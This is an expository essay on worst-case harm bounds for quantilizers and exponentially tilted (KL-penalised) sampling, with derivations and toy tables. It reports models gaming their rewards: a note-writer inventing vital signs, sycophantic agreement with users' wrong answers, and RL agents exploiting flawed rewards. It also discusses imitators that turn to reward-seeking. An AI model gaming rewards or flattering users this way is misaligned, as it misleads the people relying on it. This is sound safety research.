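# Bounds on expected harm: quantilizers compared with exponentially tilted sampling

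## Two ways of favouring high-reward outputs

Quantilization and exponential tilting both make a system that produces outputs at random, such as a language model, more likely to produce high-scoring ones. A quantilizer samples from only the best-scoring fraction of what the system would normally produce. An exponential tilt keeps every possible output but multiplies each one's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The tilt is the idealised result of the usual way of training language models against a score. The quantilizer has had much less attention, but it has a simple worst-case limit on the harm it can do. The question in comparing them is whether the tilt has a similar limit.

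A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token at each step. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a finished text gives the probability of the whole text, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over complete outputs. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats the model this way because the correctness of a proof or a program depends on the whole sequence. The distribution over outputs before any selection by score is the *base distribution*, written π0. A standard model gives positive probability to every finite sequence that its vocabulary and decoding rules allow (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*), so the base distribution includes terrible outputs, though most of them are so improbable that nobody will ever see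 them.

The score usually comes from a *reward model*, a function that takes a prompt and an output y and returns a number, the *reward* r(y), meant to measure how good the output is. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider it nearly inevitable in many settings that the reward will be an imperfect proxy for what people want. Some imperfections don't matter. As Wahi points out, a reward model that adds the same constant to every output's reward still ranks the outputs correctly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors even help training. The dangerous errors are overestimates of rare, bad outputs, because selecting for high reward makes those outputs common.

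Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give an example from clinical notes. They trained a small model to write notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, using a second model as the judge of how complete each note was. Inventing plausible vital signs made a note look more complete. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The researchers had the judge's rubric revised on the basis of eight labelled notes from the untrained model, but such a sample rarely contains the problem, and after training against the revised judge the share was 19.8%. The completeness score rose all the while. (A stronger language model, and not a physician, did the checking.)

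### A cut-off and a reweighting

Suppose a model can produce only five outputs, A to E, with the base probabilities and rewards in the table below. E has the highest reward and the lowest base probability.

A *q-quantilizer* ranks the outputs by reward, takes the top fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and samples from that part in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it keeps only D and E, whose base probabilities sum to 0.10. The other outputs get probability zero, and D and E each become ten times as likely.

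The *exponential tilt* πβ has the formula

πβ(y) = π0(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where β, the *inverse temperature*, sets how strongly the tilt favours reward, and the *normalising constant* Z is the base distribution's average of exp(β r), which makes the new probabilities add up to one. Setting β = 0 gives back the base distribution. In the example with β = 1, Z is about 5.05.

The columns headed w give the *density ratio*: an output's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the base.

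| Output | Base probability | Reward | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | w | Tilt, β = 1 | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.079 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.162 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.293 | 1.46 |
| D | 0.09 | 3 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.358 | 3.98 |
| E | 0.01 | 4 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.108 | 10.8 |

The quantilizer's density ratio jumps from 0 to 10 at the cut-off and stays there. The tilt's ratio climbs smoothly, and each extra point of reward multiplies it by e, about 2.72. (If the cut-off falls inside an output, the quantilizer takes part of that output's probability. At q = 0.2 it needs D, E and half of C, so C ends up with probability 0.5.)

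The average reward is 1.01 under the base distribution, 2.25 under this tilt and 3.10 under the quantilizer. On this list, the quantilizer has a higher average reward than the tilt, although its largest density ratio is slightly smaller. The tilt puts much of its probability on middling outputs that the quantilizer discards.

The quantilizer uses only the order of the rewards, whereas the tilt uses their size, a difference the table doesn't show. If E's reward rises from 4 to 8, the quantilizer's output distribution stays the same, because E already had the highest reward. But the tilt at β = 1 now produces E 87% of the time, and E's density ratio rises from 10.8 to about 87. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the tilt as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

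### Where the two methods come from

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a 2015 paper on "limited optimization". They are an alternative to agents that always take the action with the highest expected score. If such an agent has the task of winning money on the stock market and its score leaves out market crashes, it has no reason to avoid causing one. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for a good option without insisting on the best. If the base distribution weights each action by how likely a human would be to take it, a quantilizer's behaviour falls between imitating a person and maximising the score, and a strategy that people would almost never use stays improbable even when its score is excellent.

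The tilt has a longer and more scattered history. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through statistical physics, where it goes by the name of the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and through control theory and reinforcement learning, and remarks that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it. They arrived at it by way of a penalty. Training that simply maximises reward would push the model onto its highest-scoring outputs, so developers subtract a term for how far the model has moved from where it began. The usual measure of that movement is the *KL divergence*,

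KL(μ ‖ π0) = Σ μ(y) · log( μ(y) / π0(y) ),

which is the average of log w under the new distribution μ. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The training objective is then the expected reward minus the KL divergence divided by β:

J(μ) = E_μ[r] − (1/β) · KL(μ ‖ π0).

The tilt is the one distribution that maximises J. Dandapanthula and colleagues give a proof that needs only a few lines of algebra. Rearranging the definition of the tilt gives r(y) in terms of probabilities:

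r(y) = (1/β) · [ log Z + log( πβ(y) / π0(y) ) ].

Now average this over any candidate μ that stays within the outputs the base distribution can produce (a candidate that strays outside has infinite KL divergence and cannot win), and subtract the penalty. The terms in log π0 cancel and leave

J(μ) = (1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(μ ‖ πβ).

The first term doesn't depend on μ. The second is never positive and is zero only when μ = πβ. So the tilt is the unique maximiser, and the maximum value is (log Z)/β. The argument requires Z to be finite. Dymetman notes that this always holds when there are finitely many outputs or the reward has an upper limit.

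On the toy list, the tilt scores much higher than the quantilizer by this standard. At β = 1 the tilt has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats and J = 2.25 − 0.64, or about 1.62, which equals log Z. The base distribution scores 1.01. The quantilizer's KL divergence is log 10, about 2.30 nats, because every output it can return has a ratio of exactly ten, and its J is only 0.80. By the objective that developers use, the quantilizer is therefore worse than leaving the model alone. Yet the largest density ratios of the quantilizer and the tilt are nearly the same, at 10 and 10.8. The tilt's KL divergence is lower because KL divergence is an average, which can stay small even when one rare output becomes many times more likely.

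Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as a Bayesian update, with π0 as the prior, exp(β r) as the evidence from the reward, and the tilt as the posterior. On their reading, training is one way of approximating that posterior. Sequential Monte Carlo decoding is meant to sample from the tilt, or a close variant of it, without changing the model's weights. It extends a population of partial texts, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the others. Here β is the inverse temperature, but Dymetman, Korbak and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all use β for its reciprocal, the weight on the KL penalty, so in their formulas a large β means weak optimisation.

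The exponential weighting also makes the reward model's mistakes on high-reward outputs matter most. Zhang and colleagues studied an idealised case in which true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, and the reward model shuffles the outputs' scores without changing their overall spread. Written in terms of the inverse temperature β, their result makes the tilt's expected true quality a weighted average in which an output with reward u has weight proportional to exp(βu). The top tenth of outputs by reward carries about 40% of the weight at β = 5 and about 86% at β = 20. When they reversed the ranking of the best outputs, performance looked acceptable at small KL divergences but collapsed at larger ones. When the reward model ranked only the top 10% or so correctly, performance came close to the optimum at moderate KL. The KL divergence did not depend on how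 accurate the scoring was, so a developer who monitors only the KL divergence cannot tell whether the tilt favours good or bad outputs.

### A guarantee for costs that nobody can write down

Let the *cost* c(y) be a non-negative number that measures the harm an output does. If the developers knew c, they could subtract it from the reward and remove most of the difficulty, but they usually don't know it. The clinical notes went wrong because the judge's rubric did not penalise invented vital signs, and eight typical notes gave little reason to add such a penalty.

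A *multiplicative guarantee* gets around this by covering every cost function at once. A distribution μ has such a guarantee with factor K if

E_μ[c] ≤ K · E_π0[c] for every non-negative c.

Whatever the harm turns out to be, the new distribution's average harm is at most K times that of the base distribution. To use this guarantee, a developer needs some reason to believe that the base distribution's average harm is small, which is much easier to know than all the ways an output can be bad. The essay *when to use quantilization* illustrates this with a teacher who may forget to mention some possible failures when writing the reward function, but should not leave out the mistakes they make all the time.

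The requirement that K hold for *every* cost function is strict. Suppose that, in the toy list, E does 100 units of harm and the other outputs do none. The base distribution's expected cost is then 1. The quantilizer's is 10, the tilt's at β = 1 is 10.8, and at β = 2 it is about 37. These multipliers are E's density ratios. The worst-case cost function puts all of the harm on the output whose probability has grown by the largest factor, so the smallest K that holds for a distribution is its largest density ratio. A quantilizer's largest ratio is at most 1/q, which is why MIRI could report that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected cost of its base distribution.

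Real tilts can multiply harm by factors of this size. In a second experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues asked a language model trivia questions after the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. They allowed only two outputs, the correct answer and the user's, so that they could compute the tilt exactly. The reward came from a judge prompted to favour agreement with the user. The base model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and the tilt at β = 4 chose it 37.7% of the time. If a wrong answer has cost 1 and a right answer has cost 0, expected cost rose about twelvefold. This result covers only one cost, in a setting built to provoke the error, and doesn't show how much more another cost could have risen.

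When the number of outputs is finite, some K always exists, because no probability can exceed 1 and so no density ratio can exceed 1 divided by the base probability of the rarest output. For the toy list that limit is 100, and the tilt approaches it as β grows and the probability of E approaches 1. For a language model the limit is too large to be useful. A text of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a base probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so the limit would allow expected harm to grow by a factor of at least 10⁶⁰. A quantilizer's bound of 1/q does not depend on how rare the rarest output is. The tilt's density ratio is exp(β r(y))/Z, which is largest for the output with the highest reward. The question is whether some useful K limits this ratio however improbable that output was under the base distribution, and how K depends on β and the spread of the rewards.

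## The quantilizer's 1/q bound and its premises

For a quantilizer, the limit on the density ratio follows from how the method hands out probability. Write Q for the quantilizer's output distribution and t for the reward at the cut-off. Outputs above t have a ratio of exactly 1/q and outputs below it a ratio of zero, so only those at the cut-off need checking. They share whatever probability remains, in proportion to their base probabilities. Together, the outputs at or above the cut-off have a base probability of at least q, so no output's share of the remainder comes to more than π0(y)/q. Hence, for every output,

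Q(y) ≤ π0(y) / q.

Taylor's guarantee takes one more line. Multiply both sides by any non-negative cost and add up over all outputs:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π0(y) · c(y) = (1/q) · E_π0[c].

The proof assumes nothing about the cost c except that it is non-negative, which is needed because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites Taylor and lists limited optimisation as a complement to better oversight, because it might prevent bad behaviour that overseers missed during training.

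The bound also applies to indirect harm. An agent designed to reach only a good enough score could do so by building a second agent that maximises the score. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very rare in its base distribution. If people would delegate in this way once in a billion tasks, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in ten million.

### The most reward for a given guarantee

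Taylor also proves the converse, that limiting every expected cost means limiting every density ratio. The proof puts all the cost on one output, like the harm on E in the toy list. If some output y* has μ(y*) > K · π0(y*), then a cost of 1/π0(y*) at y* and zero everywhere else has an expected value of exactly 1 under the base distribution and more than K under μ. Breaking the limit on density ratios therefore breaks the limit on expected costs, so the two limits are equivalent. If μ can produce an output that the base distribution never produces, no K works, because a cost on that output alone has an expected value of zero under the base distribution and a positive one under μ.

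Once developers have settled on a limit of 1/q, they will want as much reward as it allows. Taylor's optimality theorem says that the quantilizer gets it. To see why, take any competitor μ whose density ratio never exceeds 1/q. Above the cut-off, the quantilizer already gives every output the most probability the limit allows, so Q(y) − μ(y) is at least zero, and r(y) − t is positive. Below the cut-off, the quantilizer gives every output zero probability, so Q(y) − μ(y) is at most zero, and r(y) − t is negative. The product is never negative in either case, and at the cut-off it is zero. Therefore

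Σ (Q(y) − μ(y)) · (r(y) − t) ≥ 0.

Since Q and μ both sum to one, the terms in t cancel, and what remains is E_Q[r] ≥ E_μ[r].

On the toy list of five outputs, the tilt at β = 1 has a largest density ratio of 10.8 and an average reward of 2.25. A quantilizer with the same largest ratio (q of about 0.092) has an average reward of 3.11. A commenter on the introductory post *explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work. Staying close to a trusted distribution is now routine, since ordinary training penalises KL divergence. The theorem supports choosing quantilization when developers have a distribution they know to be safe and know nothing about the cost except that it is never negative.

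### When the reward is wrong in the worst place

Taylor arrived at the same method from a second direction, by treating the reward as an estimate that may be wrong. Let the true value of an output be r(y) − c(y), so that c is now the amount by which the reward overestimates it. Suppose the developers know that the overestimate averages at most k under the base distribution, but not which outputs it affects. They choose a distribution μ, and then an adversary decides where the errors fall. (Taylor's own assumption is that the average error in either direction is at most k, but an adversary has no use for underestimates.)

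The adversary does the most damage by putting the whole error on the output with the largest density ratio. If that ratio is K, the expected loss is K · k, so the developers can count on a true value of

E_μ[r] − K · k.

For a fixed K, the quantilizer with q = 1/K maximizes expected reward, by the optimality theorem. The developers then have to choose q. For the toy list, the guaranteed true value E_Q[r] − k/q is as follows.

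| Average overestimate k | q = 1 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 1.60 | 2.20 | 2.60 | −1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 1.35 | 1.70 | 1.10 | −16.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.70 | −1.90 | −46.0 |

At q = 0.01 the quantilizer always returns E, which is plain maximisation, and its guarantee is very poor even when the reward is only slightly wrong on average. As k grows, the best q rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and then to 0.6. Once k exceeds 1.01, the base distribution's average reward, the guarantee is negative for every q. Taylor's version of the problem lets the agent decline to act, which is then the better choice if doing nothing has value zero.

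The best guaranteed value, v, solves E_π0[max(r − v, 0)] = k. The adversary can use the whole error budget to lower every reward above v to v, and then no way of choosing among the outputs can do better than v. With k = 0.2, C, D and E are all really worth 1.7 in this worst case, which is the highest figure in that row of the table.

### Hidden benefits as well as hidden harms

Both of Taylor's arguments assume that whatever the reward leaves out can only be bad. Carey (2019) relaxed this assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* He defines true performance as the reward r plus a hidden term h, which may be positive or negative, and takes the base distribution from human demonstrations. He assumes that h averages at least −k over the demonstrations. This assumption makes the example of the forgetful teacher precise, and *when to use quantilization*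 adds that nobody could assure good performance without some assumption of this kind.

If h never exceeds a ceiling b, a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least

E_Q[r] − k/q − ((1 − q)/q) · b.

The proof applies the 1/q bound to b − h, which can serve as the cost because it is never negative. The average of b − h is at most b + k under the base distribution, so it is at most (b + k)/q under the quantilizer. Subtracting this upper bound from b gives the two penalty terms.

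When b = 0, the last term is zero and the guarantee is the same as Taylor's. When q = 0.1 and b = 1, the last term is 9, more than twice the highest reward on the toy list. A loss of this size can occur. Suppose A, B and C each have a hidden benefit of 1, and D and E each have a hidden harm of 9. A, B and C make up 90% of the base distribution, so the benefits and harms cancel and k is zero. But a 0.1-quantilizer returns only D and E, so it loses 9 every time.

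A base distribution can look harmless because large benefits offset its large harms, and a quantilizer may then keep the harms and lose the benefits. MIRI reported Taylor's result that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and she suggested that many human actions might be like this because of their remote consequences. Measuring cost from the best possible outcome makes it non-negative, as the 1/q bound requires, but the base distribution's expected cost is then large, and multiplying it by 1/q gives a bound too large to be useful.

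Carey also states Taylor's optimality theorem for this wider setting, in a form that applies to every method. The *effective q* of a distribution μ over outputs that the base distribution can produce is one divided by its largest density ratio. For any such μ, some permitted hidden term lowers its expected performance to the guarantee of the quantilizer with that q, or below it. This term assigns an enormous harm to the output with the largest density ratio and a benefit of b to every other output. The result holds however close the method kept the other outputs to their base probabilities.

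Many algorithms add to the reward a bonus for resembling the demonstrations, and they do very badly by this standard because they then take the single action with the highest total. That action's density ratio is one divided by its base probability. If the actions form a continuum, such as the angles of a steering wheel, that probability is zero and the possible loss has no limit. A quantilizer keeps its guarantee by choosing at random among many actions.

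The quantilizer's advantage depends on the ceiling on h. If h can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −b, a maximiser is guaranteed the highest reward minus b, and imitating the demonstrations guarantees their average reward minus k. Carey proved that no other strategy has a better worst-case guarantee than the better of these two, so a quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 cannot improve on it. If h has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Any other strategy must make some action more likely than the base distribution does and another less likely. An adversary can then assign a huge harm to the first action and a benefit to the second, sized so that they cancel on average under the demonstrations, and make the strategy's expected loss arbitrarily large.

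The task determines which of these cases is realistic. A ceiling on hidden benefits seems reasonable for a narrow job with a mostly complete reward function, where the function's omissions are things that can go wrong. It seems much less reasonable for an autonomous system whose actions have wide and lasting effects.

### Carey's three experiments

Carey also tried quantilization on three control tasks, adapted from standard test environments so that the agent's reward differed from true performance. His quantilizers were small neural networks trained to imitate only the highest-reward demonstrations.

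| Task | Demonstrations | Agent's reward | True performance | Quantilizers compared with imitating all demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Speed in reaching the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean at the ankle | Distance and time before the run ended | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Somewhat worse |

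Reinforcement-learning agents that maximised the reward gamed it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent kept the ball bouncing between two bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than these agents in every task, but they clearly beat the obvious safe alternative, imitating all the demonstrations, only in Hopper. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is stronger than the results support.

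Theory would have predicted a different winner, because the guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, the one task with a ceiling on the hidden term. Carey notes that the theorem concerns the exact quantilizer, whereas his networks only approximated it and learned from a finite sample of demonstrations. The experiments used very small networks and five training runs per quantilizer, so they provide little evidence about language models in either direction.

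### How safe the base distribution has to be

The bound is 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost, so it can be low only if that cost is low. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains quantilization with a heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely to be fine, but someone who optimises as hard as possible may end up choosing only among bad apples. In a heap of 1,000, a 0.1-quantilizer picks the rotten apple with probability at most 1/100. A 0.001-quantilizer always picks the apple with the highest reward, which may be the rotten one.

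Even a low rate of harm can become far too high when multiplied by 1/q. Suppose a model produces a catastrophic output once in a million, and a company uses it for 10,000 outputs a day. Without quantilization, the model causes one catastrophe every 100 days on average. With q = 0.001, the bound allows one catastrophe per 1,000 outputs, or ten a day. The real rate reaches that limit only if all the catastrophic outputs are in the top thousandth by reward, but outputs that exploit a mistake in the reward model are likely to be there.

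To get back to one in a million after quantilizing, the company would need a base rate of harm of one in a billion. Testing could hardly establish a rate that low, because about three billion outputs would have to pass inspection without a failure before anyone could claim, with the usual 95% confidence, that the rate was no higher.

*Embedded Agency* also asks where trusted distributions come from. The usual proposal is a model that imitates people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting a language model with the statement that a good person is about to describe how they will do the task. The model may instead write as someone who only thinks of themselves as good. As developers draw more samples and keep only the best, they also become more likely to get text that no human would have written, such as the output of a deceptive AI posing as an excellent biologist. The essay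 argues that quantilizers add little safety for a given level of capability, because whatever makes a quantilizer more capable also moves it further from the trusted distribution.

A quantilizer with q = 0.001 also needs about 1,000 samples for each output it returns, which provides only log2(1000), or about 10, bits of selection. One commenter on the essay replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximisers when the imitative model is safe and the task needs little filtering, and were never meant to make imitative models safer. The commenter thinks the loss of safety from filtering matters less than the chance that the training data were unsafe to begin with.

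Prompting also weakens the guarantee. Conditioning on an event of probability p can multiply an output's probability by up to 1/p, just as quantilizing at q = p can. Carey points out in a short post that a prompted language model is in this sense already a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. This q is tiny for a long or unusual prompt, so the guarantee relative to ordinary human text is very weak.

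Even a good imitator of trustworthy people can be an unsafe base. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied an idealised imitator that predicts human behaviour using every computer program that could have produced it, giving shorter programs more weight. One such program copies the human until some event that has never happened before, then seeks reward by any means. Until the event occurs, it makes the same predictions as a program that always copies the human, so no evidence gathered before then can favour one over the other. If the extra instructions take Δ bits to write, the reward-seeking program keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the program that always copies.

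Cohen and colleagues use this argument against KL penalties, but it also applies to the 1/q bound. Once the event has happened, pure reward-seeking has a density ratio of at most about 2^Δ relative to the imitator. A limit of 1/q therefore permits pure reward-seeking whenever q is smaller than about 2^−Δ, even if the humans would never have behaved that way. More training data reduces the problem only extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

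It is uncertain how far this applies to real models, because the theorem concerns an ideal that nobody can compute. When Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent against Mistral AI's language model Mixtral, they found that the agent exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but say they lack the tools to test it. Still, the argument shows that trust in the demonstrators is not enough, because the bound multiplies the imitator's expected cost, which can be well above zero even when the demonstrators' expected cost is zero.

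### Whole outputs and single steps

The bound applies to an output as a single choice, so its meaning depends on what counts as an output. In Taylor's example of two independent games, quantilizing the pair at q = 1/8 multiplies expected cost by at most 8, whereas quantilizing each game separately at 1/8 can multiply it by 64. The larger increase is possible only when the cost depends on the combination of choices. If the total cost is the sum of the two games' costs, each part grows at most eightfold, and so does the sum.

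Taylor gave an extreme example in which an AI buys or sells one share every minute and the base distribution is a coin flip. A computer records each decision in a file as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million decisions, runs the file as a program. One possible file is the source code of a dangerous AI. An agent that writes out this file never makes any decision more than twice as likely as the coin would, but it raises the probability of the whole sequence from 2^−1,000,000 to 1.

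By the same arithmetic, a language model that quantilized every token at q = 0.5 could multiply the probability of a particular 200-token text by up to 2^200, or about 10^60. To keep the guarantee, a developer has to quantilize complete texts. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* describes doing this with current models by drawing many complete outputs, using a reward model to estimate the reward at the chosen percentile, and then sampling until an output exceeds it. An agent that works over days or weeks would likewise have to sample its whole course of action at once. Another comment gives the example of a system that quantilizes each day's trading separately, where correlations between days could add up to something worse than the single-day bound.

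### Two objections to the method itself

A critic of quantilizers has argued that they are only optimisers with a limit on how much they can output. If strategies are random strings of bits, one that takes n bits to specify turns up about once in 2^n draws, so a quantilizer with q a little below 2^−n does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, if a fixed pseudo-random generator produces a list of random strategies, one from the top 2^−n fraction will probably appear within the first few times 2^n entries, and its position takes about n bits to write down. An optimiser limited to roughly log2(1/q) bits can therefore match a q-quantilizer. The critic concluded that quantilizers were a failure, because safety researchers had already judged that restricting an AI's output was not a satisfactory way to control it.

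The equivalence is less damaging when the base distribution is human behaviour. Suppose people steer a robot by remote control to make coffee and succeed half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer built on their attempts has two bits of selection, and an optimiser with two bits could do no more than choose among four human attempts. That choice isn't dangerous if human attempts at making coffee are safe. If the base distribution were random motor commands, nearly every output would be useless twitching, and q would have to be tiny before the robot did anything useful. The critic's argument also compares only how much reward the two methods obtain. It leaves out the quantilizer's 1/q limit on the density ratio, which doesn't hold for an optimiser that always returns the same entry from a fixed list.

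Another proposal keeps the random choice but excludes the highest-scoring outputs, on the grounds that the reward is most likely to be wrong there. In the comments on *explained simply quantilizers*, one reader suggests sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of the 90th and 100th. Another replies that the lower band will usually contain bad actions too. By Taylor's theorems, lowering the band leaves the worst-case multiplier at 10, because any band that holds a tenth of the base probability makes each of its outputs ten times as likely. Lowering the band also reduces the reward. On the toy list, skipping the top 1% and taking the next 10% lowers the average reward from 3.1 to 2.9.

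That reply assumes that the developers know nothing about where the errors are. If they had good evidence that only E was badly overrated, excluding it would be worth losing 0.2 of reward. Heavy-tailed errors in the reward could justify a similar cut. But always taking the single output at the 99th percentile would be a mistake for anyone who wants a worst-case guarantee, because it would put all the probability on one output, whose density ratio would be extremely large for a long text.

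## The tilt's bound when rewards are bounded

The tilt's density ratio, exp(β r(y))/Z, is largest at r_max, the highest reward among the outputs that the base distribution can produce. (If rewards approach a ceiling without reaching it, r_max is the ceiling.) The tilt's largest density ratio is therefore

K = exp(β r_max) / Z.

Z is the base distribution's average of exp(β r), so dividing the top and bottom by exp(β r_max) gives

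K = 1 / E_π0[ exp(−β (r_max − r)) ].

Call r_max − r the *shortfall* of an output. The factor exp(−β × shortfall) equals 1 for an output with the best possible reward and gets closer to 0 as the reward gets worse. The effective q is one divided by K, so it is the base distribution's average of these factors:

effective q = E_π0[ exp(−β (r_max − r)) ].

This derivation and the worked examples that follow are calculated from the definitions, not taken from published papers, except where a paper is named.

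On the toy list at β = 1, output A contributes 0.007 to the average, B 0.015, C 0.027, D 0.033 and E 0.010. The sum is 0.092, and its reciprocal, 10.8, is E's density ratio. The tilt therefore has the same worst-case guarantee as a 0.092-quantilizer.

The tilt has the same kind of bound as the quantilizer whenever the reward has an upper limit, even if it has no lower limit. If some outputs have rewards of minus a million, their factors are practically zero, but the average factor stays positive, so K stays finite.

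The effective q is also the share of outputs we keep if we sample from the base distribution and keep each output with probability exp(−β × shortfall). The kept outputs follow the tilt. A quantilizer instead keeps every output in the top fraction q and discards the rest. Both methods take about 1/q draws to get one output.

### Four limits that need less information

Computing K exactly requires knowing the whole distribution of rewards under the base distribution. A developer who knows only one or two facts about the reward distribution can still put an upper limit on K.

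Knowing the reward range R is enough for the crudest limit. No shortfall exceeds R, so every factor is at least exp(−βR), and so is their average. Hence

K ≤ exp(βR).

The bound suits a judge that has to give a mark between 1 and 10, because the developer knows the range before seeing any output. *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (2017) proves the bound for a uniform base distribution. It also gives each output's probability a floor of exp(−βR) times its base value. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses the range limit for an arbitrary base and works with all policies whose log density ratio is at most βR. A quantilizer has no floor, since it gives outputs below its cut-off zero probability. But Carey's theorem on hidden benefits shows that the floor doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee.

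The argument predates language-model training. In differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person's data, the *exponential mechanism* picks an output with probability proportional to exp(ε s), where the score s measures how well the output fits the dataset. Jinshuo (2020) states the guarantee that McSherry and Talwar proved for it in 2007. If changing one person's record changes no score by more than Δ, then no output's probability changes by a factor of more than exp(2εΔ). This is because exp(ε s) and the normalising constant each change by a factor of at most exp(εΔ).

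The range limit is a special case of this theorem, because the base distribution is the tilt for a constant reward. If that constant is halfway between the lowest and highest rewards, no reward is more than R/2 away from it, and the theorem gives a factor of exp(2β · R/2), or exp(βR).

The same reasoning can compare a tilt towards a flawed reward with a tilt towards the true one. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the reward is never wrong by more than ε, the KL divergence from one tilt to the other is at most 2βε. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) considers two learned rewards that are each within 1/β of the truth and so differ by at most 2/β. The density ratio between their tilts is therefore at most e⁴, about 55. These guarantees are attractive because they compare the tilt with the ideal result instead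 of the base distribution, but they require the reward to be nearly right on *every* output. A judge that gives extra credit for invented vital signs fails this condition, however accurate it is on ordinary notes. The range limit on K doesn't require the reward to be accurate.

A developer who also knows the average reward r̄ under the base distribution can do better. The exponential function curves upwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average of exp(β r) is at least exp(β r̄). Putting this in place of Z gives

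K ≤ exp(β (r_max − r̄)).

Dymetman derives the same inequality for Z from the fact that KL divergence is never negative. His identity also shows that the limit from the mean is too high by a factor of exp(KL(π0 ‖ πβ)), where the divergence runs from the base distribution to the tilt. *PoEM* (2026) bounds a divergence of this form by β²R²/8, written in terms of the inverse temperature β. When βR = 1, the limit is at most 13% above the true K. When βR = 10, the same calculation shows only that the limit is too high by a factor of at most about 270,000, so it no longer guarantees that the limit is close to K.

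The other two limits depend on how often the base distribution does well. Suppose it gives a total probability of p to outputs with the maximum reward. Their factors are all 1, so the effective q is at least p and

K ≤ 1/p.

This formula does not contain β, so the tilt cannot multiply any cost by more than 1/p, however strong it is. As β grows without limit, the tilted distribution approaches the base distribution restricted to the top-scoring outputs, and K approaches 1/p. The bound is useful when many outputs share the top score, but useless when the reward is finely graded and a single text scores highest.

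For finely graded rewards, the developer can ask instead how often the base distribution comes *close* to the maximum. If outputs within δ of it have total probability p, their factors are at least exp(−βδ), and

K ≤ exp(βδ) / p.

The developer can choose the δ that gives the smallest limit. Taking δ = 0 recovers 1/p, and taking δ = R, where p = 1, recovers the range limit.

For the toy list, whose rewards have a range of 4 and an average of 1.01, the four limits compare with the true K as follows.

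| β | True K | From the range | From the mean | From the top mark (p = 0.01) | From within 1 point of the top (p = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 100 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 10.8 | 54.6 | 19.9 | 100 | 27.2 |
| 2 | 37.4 | 2,981 | 395 | 100 | 73.9 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 485 million | 3.1 million | 100 | 1,484 |

When the tilt is weak, the bound from the mean is the tightest of the four. At β = 2 the near-top bound is tighter, and at β = 5 only the bound from the top reward is useful.

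The limits from the range and the mean are too high at large β because they don't account for log K growing more slowly as β increases. The growth rate of log K at a given β equals r_max minus the tilt's average reward at that β. This gap shrinks as the average reward rises towards r_max. On the toy list, it is 2.99 at β = 0, 1.75 at β = 1 and 0.83 at β = 2. The limit from the mean uses the gap at β = 0 for every β, and the limit from the range uses R.

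### A pass-or-fail reward

Automatic checks of programs and proofs often produce only two rewards, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Take a model whose programs pass 1% of the time, and tilt it with β = 5. The effective q is

0.01 + 0.99 × exp(−5) = 0.0167,

so K is about 60. The range limit is exp(5), or 148, and the limit from the top mark is 100.

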